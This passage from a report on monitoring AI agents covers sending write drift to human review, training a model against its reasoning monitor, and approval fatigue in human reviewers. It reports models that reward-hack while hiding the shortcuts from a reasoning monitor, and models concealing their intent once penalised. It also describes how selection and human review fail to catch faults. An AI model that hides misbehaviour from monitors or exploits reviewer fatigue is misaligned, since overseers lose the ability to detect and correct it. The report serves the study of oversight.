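These tests did not include write drift. The system can't yet reverse a change, so it sends every case of write drift to a person, even if the change is easy to undo. Missing a change would be worse, because if the system went back to an earlier step after the agent had paid a bill, the agent might pay it again.

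### Training a model against its monitor

The interventions described so far change a single output or run without changing the model's weights. A developer can also use a monitor's verdicts to train the model. This may reduce the behaviour the monitor flags, but it may also teach the model to continue that behaviour in forms the monitor misses.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that during a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The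 share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor based on the written reasoning would have detected fewer shortcuts even as the total rose. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

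OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar result. Penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

Intervening during generation carries a milder version of this risk. If a system generates five outputs and keeps the one with the best monitor score, it favours outputs whose faults the monitor can't detect. This selection doesn't change the model, but if a company later trains its model on outputs that the monitor approved, the monitor becomes part of the training.

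### What do people do with alarms?

Many of these systems fall back on a person, but there is little measured evidence on how well people handle drift alarms. The closest evidence is about permission prompts, which coding tools show before many ordinary actions as well as suspicious ones.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove that people are careless. The test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax reports that the human testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic describes this "approval fatigue" as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

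The form of the question may affect how users respond. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual prompts. This may be because people read a plan more carefully than a single command, or because plans need changing more often.

A monitor that rarely alerts people could avoid some of this fatigue. AINews reports that a monitor at OpenAI processed tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs in about five months and sent around 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about 200 a month, few enough for people to read each one properly, but these figures don't measure how often the reviewers made the right decision.

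Vasudev and colleagues' comparison would work for human review too. Researchers could run the same tasks with and without reviewers, then count the failures the reviewers prevented and the good runs they stopped or delayed.
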